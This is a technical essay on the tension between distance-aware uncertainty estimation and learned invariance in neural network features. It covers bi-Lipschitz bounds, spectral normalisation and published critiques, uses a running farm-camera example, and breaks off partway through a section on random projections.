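# Distance awareness and learned invariance in neural representations

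## What do distance awareness and invariance each ask of a network?

A machine-learning model is distance-aware if its uncertainty grows as inputs get further from its training data. It is invariant to a change in the input, such as different lighting in a photograph, if its internal representation of the input stays the same. Both properties matter for deciding when an automatic system should leave a decision to a person, and both constrain the same part of a neural network.

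Suppose a farm uses a network to sort field-camera pictures into cows and sheep. All the training pictures were taken in daytime, and the farmer wants the system to pass a picture to a person whenever it shows something unfamiliar. The system can err in two ways. If a cow walks past at night, the system may call for a person because the pixels resemble nothing in the training set, even though the animal is an ordinary cow. If a horse walks past in good light, the system may label it a cow with high confidence, so no person checks the picture. Both errors matter because, as Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, overconfidence undermines trust in a model, while too little confidence makes its predictions so cautious that they lose their value.

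### Features, uncertainty and collapse

A network that classifies images has two parts, a feature extractor and an output layer. The feature extractor turns the pixel values into a vector of numbers, called the representation or the features. The output layer turns that vector into one score per class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The output layer cannot recover information that the extractor discards.

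The horse is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) define it as uncertainty that is high for an input unlike those seen before and falls once that input joins the training set and the model updates. Training on labelled pictures of horses would therefore reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a picture so blurred that cow and sheep are equally plausible, and it remains however much data the farmer collects.

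Softmax probabilities are a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty. Each class score is an inner product between the features and a weight vector for that class, so confidence depends on the features' distance from the boundary between classes, not on their distance from the training data. Features far out on the cow side of a boundary, beyond every cow in the training set, can get a higher cow probability than the training cows. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained several networks on the same data, the softmax entropy (how evenly the probability spreads over the classes) for the same unfamiliar input could be low, high or intermediate, depending on the network.

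One fix is to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, but this works only if unfamiliar inputs get unfamiliar features, and often they do not. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this failure feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. The extractor maps distinct inputs, including unfamiliar ones, to nearly the same features. If the horse's features coincide with those of a cow, no calculation on the features can tell the two apart.

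In a small experiment on feature collapse, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*) trained a network to separate two blobs of points in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The unconstrained network squashed the plane almost onto a line, and one grid point that lay well away from both blobs ended up on top of the data of one class. The training loss allows this because it depends only on the training points, so it favours features that separate the two blobs and puts no condition on what happens elsewhere. Collapse can even improve accuracy by removing variation that is irrelevant to the label.

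### The definition of distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, gave the property a formal definition. Take a space of possible inputs with a distance ‖x − x′‖, and let D be the part of that space from which the training data come. A model is distance aware if some summary u(x) of its prediction, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

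u(x) = v(d(x, D)), where d(x, D) is the average of ‖x − x′‖² over x′ in D,

and v is a monotonic function, so that uncertainty rises with distance. The definition leaves open which distance to use and requires only a suitable one. For sentences, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, mean a distance that reflects similarity of meaning, as opposed to the number of edits that turn one sentence into the other.

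Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness with a worst-case argument. Training data carry no information about the right answers outside D, so they suppose that those answers could be anything, including whatever hurts the model most. For a broad family of scoring rules, the best strategy is then to use the model's own prediction for inputs in D and to give every class equal probability for inputs outside it. This requires the model to tell whether an input belongs to D, so they conclude that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates. That conclusion is a little stronger than the argument supports, because distance shows whether an input belongs to D only if the chosen distance separates members from non-members. The worst-case assumption is also severe, and Liu and colleagues concede in the 2022 paper that an uneven prediction can still be sensible when an unfamiliar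 class is closely related to a known one, as pickup trucks are to trucks.

The standard example of a distance-aware model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value at a new input from its similarity to each training input. With the usual kernel, two inputs at distance r have similarity exp(−r²/2l), where l sets how fast similarity fades with distance. With a single noise-free training point, the variance of the prediction is 1 − exp(−r²/l), which is zero at the training point and rises towards 1 as the input moves away.

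Taken literally, though, the definition can make a model more certain in a gap between clusters than on its own training data. Suppose half of the training data lies at −1 on a line and half at +1. The average squared distance to the data is 1 from the empty midpoint and 2 from the point +1, so a model that followed the formula exactly would be more certain at the midpoint. The 2022 version drops the square, which makes both averages 1. This is better, but the model should still be less certain in the gap. A Gaussian process whose similarity fades quickly with distance is uncertain there, because its variance depends mostly on the nearest training points. It is therefore more useful to read the definition loosely, as requiring that uncertainty grow as an input moves away from the training data, under a stated distance.

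### Sensitivity and smoothness

A Gaussian process on raw pixels generalises poorly, so the usual design places it, or some other distance-sensitive output layer, on top of a feature extractor. This reintroduces collapse, which van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute to the training objective. Once the model fits the data, the remaining term to minimise is the log-determinant of the matrix of similarities between training features, which shrinks as the features become more similar.

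Liu and colleagues therefore set two conditions. The output layer must respond to distance in feature space, and the extractor h must carry distances in input space over into feature space. The second condition has a standard mathematical form. A map h is bi-Lipschitz if there are fixed factors L1 and L2, with 0 < L1 < L2, such that for every pair of inputs x and y

L1 ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L2 ‖x − y‖.

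The lower bound, called sensitivity, keeps the distance between two inputs' features at or above a fixed fraction of the distance between the inputs, which rules out collapse. The upper bound, called smoothness, prevents a small change in the input, such as faint pixel noise, from moving the features far. A model without smoothness generalises badly. Smoothness alone does not help detect novel inputs, because a function that sends every input to the same vector satisfies any upper bound even though its features have collapsed completely.

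### Why a residual block keeps distances

Many image networks consist of residual blocks, groups of layers that compute some g(x) and add it to their input, so that f(x) = x + g(x). Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor c, with c below 1, which means that ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ c ‖x − y‖ for all x and y. The difference between two outputs is (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)), and the triangle inequality bounds its length from above:

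‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − y‖.

The same inequality in its reverse form, by which the length of a sum is at least the difference of the two lengths, bounds it from below:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖x − y‖.

The block is therefore bi-Lipschitz, with L1 = 1 − c and L2 = 1 + c. The shortcut carries the input through unchanged, and g is too weak to cancel it.

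The appendix of *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) incorrectly gives the lower factor as 1/(1 + c) instead of 1 − c. For example, g(x) = −cx multiplies every distance by exactly c, and the resulting block f(x) = (1 − c)x multiplies every distance by exactly 1 − c. At c = 0.5 distances halve, but the printed factor would guarantee that they keep at least two thirds of their length. Smith and colleagues take the result from *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018), which correctly shows that the inverse of the block stretches distances by at most 1/(1 − c). This is equivalent to a lower factor of 1 − c. Smith and colleagues also use 1 − c in the proof of their main theorem, so the error does not affect it.

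The factors of successive blocks multiply, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Ten blocks with c = 0.5 have a lower factor of about one thousandth and an upper factor of about 58. With c = 0.9, the lower factor is one ten-billionth. At c = 1, which the proposition of Liu and colleagues formally allows, the lower factor is zero and the bound no longer guarantees that distances are preserved. For example, g(x) = −x cancels the input. These are worst cases, and a given network may preserve distances far better than its bound.

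Spectral normalisation is the usual way to keep c small. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix stretches Euclidean distances by at most the matrix's largest singular value. After each training step, the procedure estimates this value and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen cap, scales the matrix down so that the estimate equals the cap. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches a distance, so a chain of capped layers stretches distances by at most the product of the caps. This bound applies to Euclidean distance between pixel vectors. Distance awareness is defined with respect to a suitable distance, and spectral normalisation does not ensure that Euclidean distance is suitable.

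### Four methods that use such features

Methods that estimate uncertainty from one forward pass of one network go by the name of deterministic uncertainty methods. Their attraction is speed, since the main alternative, an ensemble, runs several networks on every input. Four of them recur in the literature:

- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), by van Amersfoort and colleagues in 2020, learns a centre for each class in feature space and takes the distance from an input's features to the nearest centre as the uncertainty.
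- SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), by Liu and colleagues, replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, which it approximates with a fixed set of random cosine functions of the features.
- DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), by van Amersfoort and colleagues in 2021, also puts a Gaussian process on the features but approximates it with a small set of learned reference points, known as inducing points.
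- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), by Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the ordinary softmax classifier, fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features after training, and reads a low density as high epistemic uncertainty.

SNGP, DUE and DDU rely on spectral normalisation and residual blocks. DUQ instead adds a loss term that penalises the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input for being larger or smaller than a target size. The DUQ paper found that penalising only large gradients did not give the desired sensitivity. It calls its explanation of the two-sided penalty speculative, because the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient, where collapse is still possible.

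This family of methods is still in use. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimation, covers DUQ and DDU and describes DDU's feature map as approximately bi-Lipschitz. Real networks, however, break the conditions of the bound above. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, repeats an earlier warning that the reliability of such estimates depends on architecture and training choices.

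### Invariance and the two kinds of shift

An extractor h is invariant to a change t if h(t(x)) = h(x) for every input x. Convolutional networks are partly invariant to shifts by design, because they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A cow a few pixels further to the left produces much the same response. Other invariances come from training. In data augmentation, engineers add altered copies of the training inputs with the labels unchanged, such as a mirror image of a cow still labelled "cow". The loss then favours features that do not depend on which way the animal faces. Ordinary labels have a similar effect, because giving many different-looking cows the same label trains the network to ignore their differences.

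Nuisance variation, the kind worth ignoring, changes the input without changing the right answer for the task. Time of day is a nuisance when the task is to name the animal, but it determines the answer when the task is to report whether the animals are out at night. An exactly invariant extractor gives two different inputs identical features, which can contradict the lower bound that distance awareness relies on.

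The farm's two troublesome pictures depart from the training data in different ways. The horse is a semantic shift, a change in what the input is about, here a class absent from training. The cow at night is a covariate shift, a change in appearance that leaves the right label the same. The farmer wants the horse flagged, but flagging the cow wastes a person's time unless the classifier fails to recognise cows in the dark.

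Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike the training data. Researchers usually grade it by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If horses are the positive cases and daytime cows the negative ones, an AUROC of 1 means that every horse gets a higher uncertainty than every daytime cow, while random scoring would give 0.5. AUROC depends on which inputs the experimenter counts as positive. If night-time cows are among the positives, giving them high uncertainty raises a detector's AUROC, even though the farmer may regard those flags as mistakes.

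## When do the two requirements contradict each other?

If the invariance is exact, the contradiction is immediate. Let T be a change that leaves the right answer alone, such as turning a daytime picture of a cow into a night-time one. Suppose that the extractor f is invariant to T, so that f(Tx) = f(x), and that the two pictures differ, so that ‖x − Tx‖ > 0. The lower bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition then requires

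L1 ‖x − Tx‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(Tx)‖ = 0.

If an extractor is exactly invariant to T, it maps x and Tx to the same point, so the lower bi-Lipschitz bound requires L1 times the distance between x and Tx to be at most 0. When x and Tx differ, that distance is positive, which gives L1 ≤ 0, but the bi-Lipschitz condition requires L1 > 0. So no extractor can be both exactly invariant to T and bi-Lipschitz on a set of inputs that contains two such points.

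The proof needs only one pair of pictures. Restricting the condition to realistic inputs does not help, because a cow at night is a realistic picture. The proof works for any distance that is not zero between x and Tx. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) describes feature collapse itself as a learned invariance. Merging a night-time cow with a daytime cow is the same operation as merging a horse with a cow, and only the task makes the first desirable and the second not.

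A classifier can make invariant predictions without invariant features. With an ordinary output layer, moving the features at right angles to every class's weight vector changes no score, so the two cows could have different features and still get identical predictions. This doesn't hold for a Gaussian process on the features, because its similarity falls with the distance between feature vectors in any direction. The conflict therefore affects the uncertainty estimate in SNGP and DUE.

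### Approximate invariance

Trained networks are seldom exactly invariant, and the farmer does not need them to be. It is enough that the horse's features lie farther from those of the daytime cows than the night-time cow's features do. Let Dn be the input distance from a daytime cow to the same cow at night, and Ds the input distance from that daytime cow to the horse. The lower bound puts the night-time cow at least L1·Dn away in feature space. The upper bound puts the horse at most L2·Ds away. The horse can end up farther away only if L1·Dn < L2·Ds, which is the same as

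L2/L1 > Dn/Ds.

Suppose that Dn = 30 and Ds = 10. These numbers are invented, but nightfall plausibly changes more pixels than swapping one brown animal for another. The ratio L2/L1 must then exceed 3. One residual block with c = 0.5 has L1 = 0.5 and L2 = 1.5, a ratio of exactly 3. The block places the night-time cow at least 0.5 × 30 = 15 away and the horse at most 1.5 × 10 = 15 away, so the best possible outcome is a tie. However the farmer trains this block, a detector that ranks pictures by feature distance will never rank the horse as more unusual than the night-time cow.

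Meeting the condition makes the right order possible, but does not ensure it. The horse is certain to lie farther away only if its smallest permitted distance exceeds the largest permitted distance of the night-time cow, which means L1·Ds > L2·Dn, or

L2/L1 < Ds/Dn.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is one third, and no map can satisfy the condition because L2/L1 is never below 1. So when the nuisance change is the larger of the two, tight bounds force the wrong order, and with loose bounds the order depends on training. Tight bounds are useful when the nuisance change is the smaller one. If Dn were 8 and Ds still 10, any extractor with a ratio below 1.25 would put the horse farther away.

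The farmer can move from the first case to the second by changing the training data, because uncertainty depends on the distance to the nearest training picture. If the training set includes cows at night, a new night-time cow may be only 8 from the nearest training picture, even though it is still 30 from the daytime ones. The network can then keep day and night apart in its features and be confident about both. The two requirements therefore conflict over nuisance variation that the training data do not cover, which is also where the farmer most needs a reliable warning.

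### How depth loosens the constraint

A block whose added part g stretches distances by at most c has a ratio L2/L1 of (1 + c)/(1 − c), and the ratios of successive blocks multiply. For twelve blocks the figures are:

| Cap c | Ratio per block | Lower factor, 12 blocks | Upper factor, 12 blocks | Ratio, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.00024 | 130 | 531,441 |
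| 0.9 | 19 | 10⁻¹² | 2,213 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

A single block with c = 0.5 could at best make the two distances compared in the farmer's pictures equal, because it can change their ratio by at most the required factor of 3. Twelve such blocks could change the ratio by a factor of up to 531,441, which is 177,147 times what is required.

A small example shows that a network can use the full range the bi-Lipschitz bounds allow. Its input is two numbers per picture, one for lighting and one for the kind of animal. The daytime cow is at (0, 0), the night-time cow at (30, 0) and the horse at (0, 10). Each block adds to its input a copy in which the lighting number is multiplied by −0.5 and the animal number by 0.5, so it halves differences in lighting and multiplies differences in animal by 1.5. The weight matrix has largest singular value 0.5, which is within the cap. A ReLU does not affect this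 if the bias terms are large enough to keep its input positive, since a constant shift changes no distance. After twelve blocks the night-time cow is 0.007 from the daytime cow, and the horse is about 1,300 away. For practical purposes this network is invariant to lighting, and it satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition exactly.

Swapping the two signs leaves the caps and bounds unchanged, but it puts the horse 0.0024 from the daytime cow and the night-time cow about 3,900 away. With the Gaussian process described earlier (l = 1, and the daytime cow as the only training point), the variance at the horse is about six millionths of its maximum. The horse is still mistaken for a cow, even though the lower bound rules out complete collapse. Shortening l, the length over which similarity fades, would not fix the detector, because differences in lighting between ordinary training cows would then look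 enormous.

At c = 0.9, near invariance can become exact invariance in practice. A distance of 30 can shrink to 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, rounds away a difference that small between numbers of ordinary size. The stored features can then be identical, although the lower bound holds mathematically.

The designer needs a very small cap to get a bound that restricts anything on this example. Twelve blocks keep their combined ratio below 3 only if c is below about 0.046. The favourable case with Dn = 8 requires a ratio below 1.25, so c must be below about 0.009. Blocks with such small caps barely alter their input. One reason Liu and colleagues give for relaxing the constraint is that too strict a cap pushes each block towards the identity map, which limits what the network can learn. They call strict preservation of distance "both impossible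 and likely undesirable", and aim for an approximate version.

Their method for choosing c favours accuracy. They advise trying values such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2 and keeping the smallest that preserves the original model's predictive performance. For their image classifiers they chose c = 6, which is too high for the proposition to give a positive lower bound. They suspect that the normalisation step only loosely controls how much a convolutional layer stretches distances, so a cap of 6 does not mean that the layers stretch them sixfold.

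Training may still find a much better network than these worst cases. In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues trained a network of twelve residual layers to separate two crescents of points in the plane. With spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process output layer, the network's uncertainty grew away from the data much as that of an exact Gaussian process does. Without the normalisation, the uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the boundary between the classes. Normalisation therefore changed what the network learned, and the worst-case bound cannot explain why. The test is also an easy one, because points in the plane have no property like lighting that the network should ignore, and ordinary distance is the obvious way to compare them.

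### Is the preserved distance one of meaning?

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues replied to the whole objection by claiming that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads the features to preserve a semantically meaningful distance on the data manifold (the set of inputs that actually occur), rather than a naive one such as the squared distance between pixels. If that is right, the night-time cow is already close to the daytime cow in the meaningful distance, and the two requirements don't conflict. Liu and colleagues argued that the upper bound stops the features from reacting strongly to meaningless changes in the pixels, and that the lower bound stops them from ignoring meaningful ones.

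Each reason describes only part of what its bound does. The upper bound limits the representation's response to every small change, including the few strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. The lower bound prevents the representation from ignoring any large change, including nightfall. The two reasons are compatible only if meaningless changes are small and meaningful changes are large in the chosen distance. A semantic distance meets this condition by definition, which makes the claim circular. For Euclidean distance between pixels, the condition is an empirical assumption, and the farmer's pictures are a counterexample.

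The method controls Euclidean distance. Spectral normalisation limits only Euclidean stretching. The proof of the lower bound starts from the length of x − x′ in feature space and can end with a multiple of the input distance only if the two are equal. SNGP's Gaussian process uses Euclidean distance between features, so the input distance must be Euclidean too.

Using a semantic distance in the proposition does not avoid this, because the proposition then needs a premise that the cap does not guarantee. Suppose the two cows are 30 apart in pixels but only 1 apart in meaning. A layer with c = 0.5 can change its output by up to 15 between them, but the premise allows a change of at most 1, the semantic distance.

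The normalisation step takes only a weight matrix and a cap, so it also receives no information about meaning. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues sketch a way to define a semantic distance: list the attributes of an input, such as the objects in a picture, the colours and the camera angle, and have an expert weight them by importance. A farmer identifying the species would give lighting almost no weight, while a farmer checking whether the animals are out at night would give it a great deal. The two farmers would get different semantic distances for the same pair of pictures. With equal caps, however, spectral normalisation imposes the same constraint on the networks trained for each task, so any difference between their features must come from the labels.

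### The 2022 version of the reply

By 2022, Liu and colleagues had acknowledged the objection that spectral normalisation appears to act on a surface distance, such as the Euclidean distance between pixels, and asked what this implies for the semantic distance. If the surface distance of a pair is k times its semantic distance, the upper bound still holds for the semantic distance of that pair, with L2 replaced by k·L2. If the semantic distance is k times the surface distance, the lower bound still holds, with L1 replaced by L1/k. The printed definition has the ratio upside down (semantic over surface), but the inequalities are correct once it is inverted.

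This result is correct but guarantees little. If the semantic distance is 1 between the two cows and 20 between the cow and the horse, then the cows' surface distance of 30 is 30 times too large, and the horse's surface distance of 10 is half what it should be. For twelve blocks with c = 0.5, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound was 531,441 in surface terms. Translating the bounds into semantic terms multiplies that ratio by 30 × 2, to about 32 million. The surface bounds already allowed either animal to end up nearer, and the semantic bounds are even looser. If the semantic distance between the two cows is exactly zero, no finite k exists and the upper bound has no semantic counterpart.

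Liu and colleagues concede that the guarantee is loose, because it places the same limits on every direction of change. They contrast it with data augmentation, which trains the network to ignore some changes and respond to others, and so gives a stronger guarantee near the training data but none far from it. Contrastive learning (training a network to pull similar pairs of inputs together and push dissimilar ones apart) and pretraining on large datasets also bring in outside knowledge about similarity. Their language experiment relies on that knowledge. They capped a single layer near the output of BERT, a pretrained language model, and left its hidden layers without normalisation because they thought pretraining had already taught it to preserve distances and more regularisation might do harm.

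One measurement by Liu and colleagues bears directly on whether the distances in SNGP's features follow meaning. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used CIFAR-100, similar photographs in a hundred other classes, as the unfamiliar inputs. Their uncertainty score was the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class centre, scaled by the spread of the training features. An ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.891, and SNGP reached 0.742. They suggest that networks with a Gaussian process layer probably keep background features, which confound the score. When they subtracted the distance to a single Gaussian distribution fitted to all the training data, SNGP's AUROC rose to 0.899.

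Spectral normalisation is not the main cause of that drop, since the Gaussian process layer scored 0.767 without it, while normalisation with an ordinary output layer scored 0.892. Confidence taken from SNGP's class probabilities also did well, at 0.905. But if Liu and colleagues are right about the background, raw distance in SNGP's features measures much besides the subject of the picture.

Postels and colleagues take a similar view of the constraint, noting that a bi-Lipschitz condition always depends on a fixed distance, that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data, and that spectral normalisation amounts to choosing the Euclidean one. They argue that, depending on the choice, the features may discard useful information or react too strongly. They contrast this approach with methods that make a network retain information without specifying a distance, for instance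 by training it to reconstruct its input. These methods avoid the choice of distance but still conflict with exact invariance, because features that allow perfect reconstruction must differ for any two different images.

### Mathematics and the choice of distance

The proof of exact conflict and the ratio condition hold for every distance, and Liu and colleagues themselves reject strict preservation. One mathematical point counts against their 2020 claim, because capping the weights establishes the two bounds for Euclidean distance, but for a semantic distance the bounds weaken by an amount that depends on how far the two distances disagree.

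The rest of the dispute is about which distance to use. In pixel distance, the night-time cow is 30 away and the horse 10, so the proof applies and the two requirements conflict. In semantic distance, the cow is 1 away and the horse 20, so the conflict disappears, and any extractor with a ratio below 20 in that distance would be sure to put the horse farther away. But the cap on the weights does not guarantee such a ratio in semantic distance. Liu and colleagues' proof relies on Euclidean distance, while the relevance of their reply depends on semantic distance, so the reply works only where the two roughly agree. Whether they agree for photographs has to be measured.

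## What do the networks used in practice preserve?

The lower bound for residual blocks assumes that a block outputs as many numbers as it receives, but image classifiers don't meet this assumption. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, and a typical classifier reduces it to a few hundred features. Smith and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this reduction alone makes a bi-Lipschitz network impossible, and tried to work out which distances are still preserved.

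### Fewer numbers out than in

Their Theorem 1 states that no map from n numbers to m numbers is bi-Lipschitz if m is smaller than n. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous and never sends two different inputs to the same output. If such a map existed, one could pad its output with zeros to get n numbers, and the padded map would still be continuous and one-to-one. By a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer, the set of padded outputs would then contain a small n-dimensional ball around each of its points. This is impossible because the last number of every padded output is zero. The same argument applies to inputs within a small ball around a single picture of a cow.

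The network's derivative suggests how a picture can move far while its features barely change. Near a picture x, a small change t alters the features by about Jt, where J is the m × n matrix of derivatives at x. With 3,072 pixel values and 640 features, at least 2,432 independent directions t give Jt = 0. A step of length ε in such a direction still changes the features by an amount of order ε², because the network is nonlinear. Suppose the picture moves a total distance of 10 in such steps, with J recomputed each time and each step's direction kept close to the previous one. With steps of 0.1, the feature change adds up to the order of 100 × 0.01 = 1. With steps of 0.001, it is of the order of 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01.

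Liu and colleagues accepted this in their 2022 paper, and gave the loss of dimensions as a reason why distance cannot be strictly preserved. Later in the paper, they still describe spectral normalisation as a guarantee over the entire input space, but the proposition they cite for it assumes equal dimensions.

### Dropping pixels

Most convolutional networks lose information when they shrink an image with strided convolutions, in which the filter moves two positions at a time. This gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by deleting every second row and column. Pooling layers can be split in the same way. Smith and colleagues could therefore treat a network as a chain of residual blocks, which spectral normalisation can constrain, and deletions, which have no parameters to learn.

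A row of pixels with the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on forms very fine white and black stripes. If the network keeps every second pixel, it gets 1, 1, 1, the same result as for a row of ones. Engineers call this aliasing, when a fine pattern becomes indistinguishable from a coarse one. If the stripes move by one pixel, the result is −1, −1, −1, so it changes from white to black.

By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a pattern is recoverable after deleting samples if it contains no frequency above half the new sampling rate. Blurring the image first removes higher frequencies, so fine stripes become even grey. This saves no information, since the same quantity of numbers is deleted either way, but it makes the loss predictable.

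Two such layers shrink each side of the image by a factor of 4, so the network can then resolve frequencies only up to a quarter of the original maximum. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is roughly the content of an 8 × 8 thumbnail.

### A theorem about blurred images

Smith and colleagues then asked whether residual blocks preserve distances between blurred images. Let H be a low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above the limit. Their Theorem 2 concerns a block f(x) = x + g(x), where g consists of convolutions, ReLUs and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales each channel) and stretches distances by at most c, with c below 1. In the form that their proof gives, it reads

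‖H(f(x)) − H(f(y))‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖H(x) − H(y)‖.

The theorem also requires low frequencies to dominate the difference between the two images at the input to each ReLU. This means that the low band contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width.

The argument follows the one for ordinary distances, with one addition. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor, so a capped convolution cannot enlarge the low-frequency part of a difference. A ReLU is harder to handle because it sets some pixels to zero, which mixes frequencies. The proof treats this mixing as smoothing, which can only remove content from the dominant band. So g shrinks blurred distances, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality. Since deletion does not affect low frequencies, the bound would also hold for the strided layers.

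The step about the ReLU is wrong because it adds the strengths of the mixed frequencies as positive amounts, although frequencies can also cancel each other. A four-pixel image gives a counterexample to the theorem. Let x = (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, −0.9), compare it with a blank image of zeros, and let H keep only the average. The condition holds, because the Fourier transform of the difference has size 2.4 at frequency zero and 2.0 at every other frequency. The ReLU turns x into (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0), which raises its average from 0.6 to 0.825. Now let g(x) be −8/11 times the ReLU of x, so that c is about 0.73. The block returns (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.9), whose average is zero, and leaves the blank image unchanged. The two averages are therefore equal, although they should differ by at least 0.16 according to the theorem.

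Even without this error, the theorem would cover a whole network only if low frequencies dominated the difference at every intermediate layer. Smith and colleagues say they cannot prove this condition, so their case depends on their measurements.

### What the trained networks did

They trained Wide ResNets, a common type of residual network, on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10. For pairs of images from each set, they checked whether g reduced the low-frequency distance. The table gives the share of cases in which it did, from the worst block to the best.

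| Cap on g | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.69 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.61 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No normalisation | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 1.00 |

The theorem's conclusion held far more often than its condition. Low frequencies dominated the difference for 86% of the FashionMNIST inputs, but for only 18% to 28% after the first two blocks.

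The first row of the table may be uninformative. Smith and colleagues define the check in two ways, once with the filter applied after g and once with it applied before. If they ran it with the filter first, every network capped below 1 passes automatically, because such a g shrinks the distance between any two inputs, blurred or not.

On CIFAR-10, the networks without any normalisation (last row) passed in every case, in all thirteen blocks. On FashionMNIST they did about as well as networks with a cap of 9. Networks with loose caps often violated the condition early in training but satisfied it later. Smith and colleagues report this without a theoretical explanation and take it as a reason why caps above 1 work in practice. But if ordinary training produces the same behaviour without a cap, the behaviour cannot explain what the cap adds. On this test, spectral normalisation made a clear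 difference only in the early blocks of the networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST.

The test also compares only images of the kind used in training with each other. Feature collapse is mainly a concern for unfamiliar images, which matter most for uncertainty.

Smith and colleagues also used networks that were closer to the theory than the usual ones. They moved batch normalisation out of g and replaced the strided convolution that ResNets often place on the shortcut with blurring and deletion. That convolution changes the shortcut's input, which the argument assumes passes through unchanged. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) also removes batch normalisation from SNGP before comparing it with a certified design, because batch normalisation can rescale another layer's stretch factor in unexpected ways.

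### Searching for collapsed pairs

Feature collapse may be easy to produce even if it is rare among natural images. Smith and colleagues wrote an algorithm that starts from an image and takes many small random steps. Before each step, it removes the component of that step that would change the distance from the original features most quickly. The image drifts away from the original while its features stay nearly the same.

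On CIFAR-10 the search moved images by about 4.47 in pixel distance, while the features moved by 0.67 in networks without normalisation and by 0.89 with a cap of 0.9. The cap made the features move about a third more, but the search could still change the images a lot while changing the features little. When Smith and colleagues restricted the search to low-frequency changes, the features moved less, by 0.48 without a cap and 0.63 with it. If residual blocks reliably preserved coarse differences, low-frequency changes should have been the hardest to make without moving the features.

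Smith and colleagues then inserted low-pass filters after every residual block, which forces low frequencies to dominate. In these networks the search no longer found low-frequency changes that left the features in place. It still found high-frequency ones, because the filters remove high frequencies. Smith and colleagues also report, without giving a figure, that the filters lowered accuracy a lot. This is probably because the classifier relies on fine detail, so a network that provably keeps the coarse picture may have to give up information it needs for its task.

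### Do photographs escape the theorem?

Theorem 1 covers every possible array of pixel values, nearly all of which look like television static, but the farmer only needs distances between photographs. If photographs lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space, a network could reduce the number of dimensions and still preserve distances on that surface. Liu and colleagues made this reply in 2020, citing work on approximate isometry after dimensionality reduction.

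The reply is mathematically sound. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder with Injectivity Guarantee* that a compact, connected manifold of dimension k has a bi-Lipschitz map into a space of between k and 2k dimensions, so 640 features suffice for such a manifold of up to 320 dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) restates a classic result that a bi-Lipschitz map preserves the dimension of a set, so fewer than k features can never be enough. Neither result limits how far apart the factors L1 and L2 are, and a map with a tiny L1 would be of no use to a detector.

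Random projections give a bound with actual numbers. Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, review a result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss for P points. If one projects the points onto M random directions and rescales, all distances between them change by at most a fraction ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

M ≥ (8 ln P + 4 ln(2/δ)) / ε².

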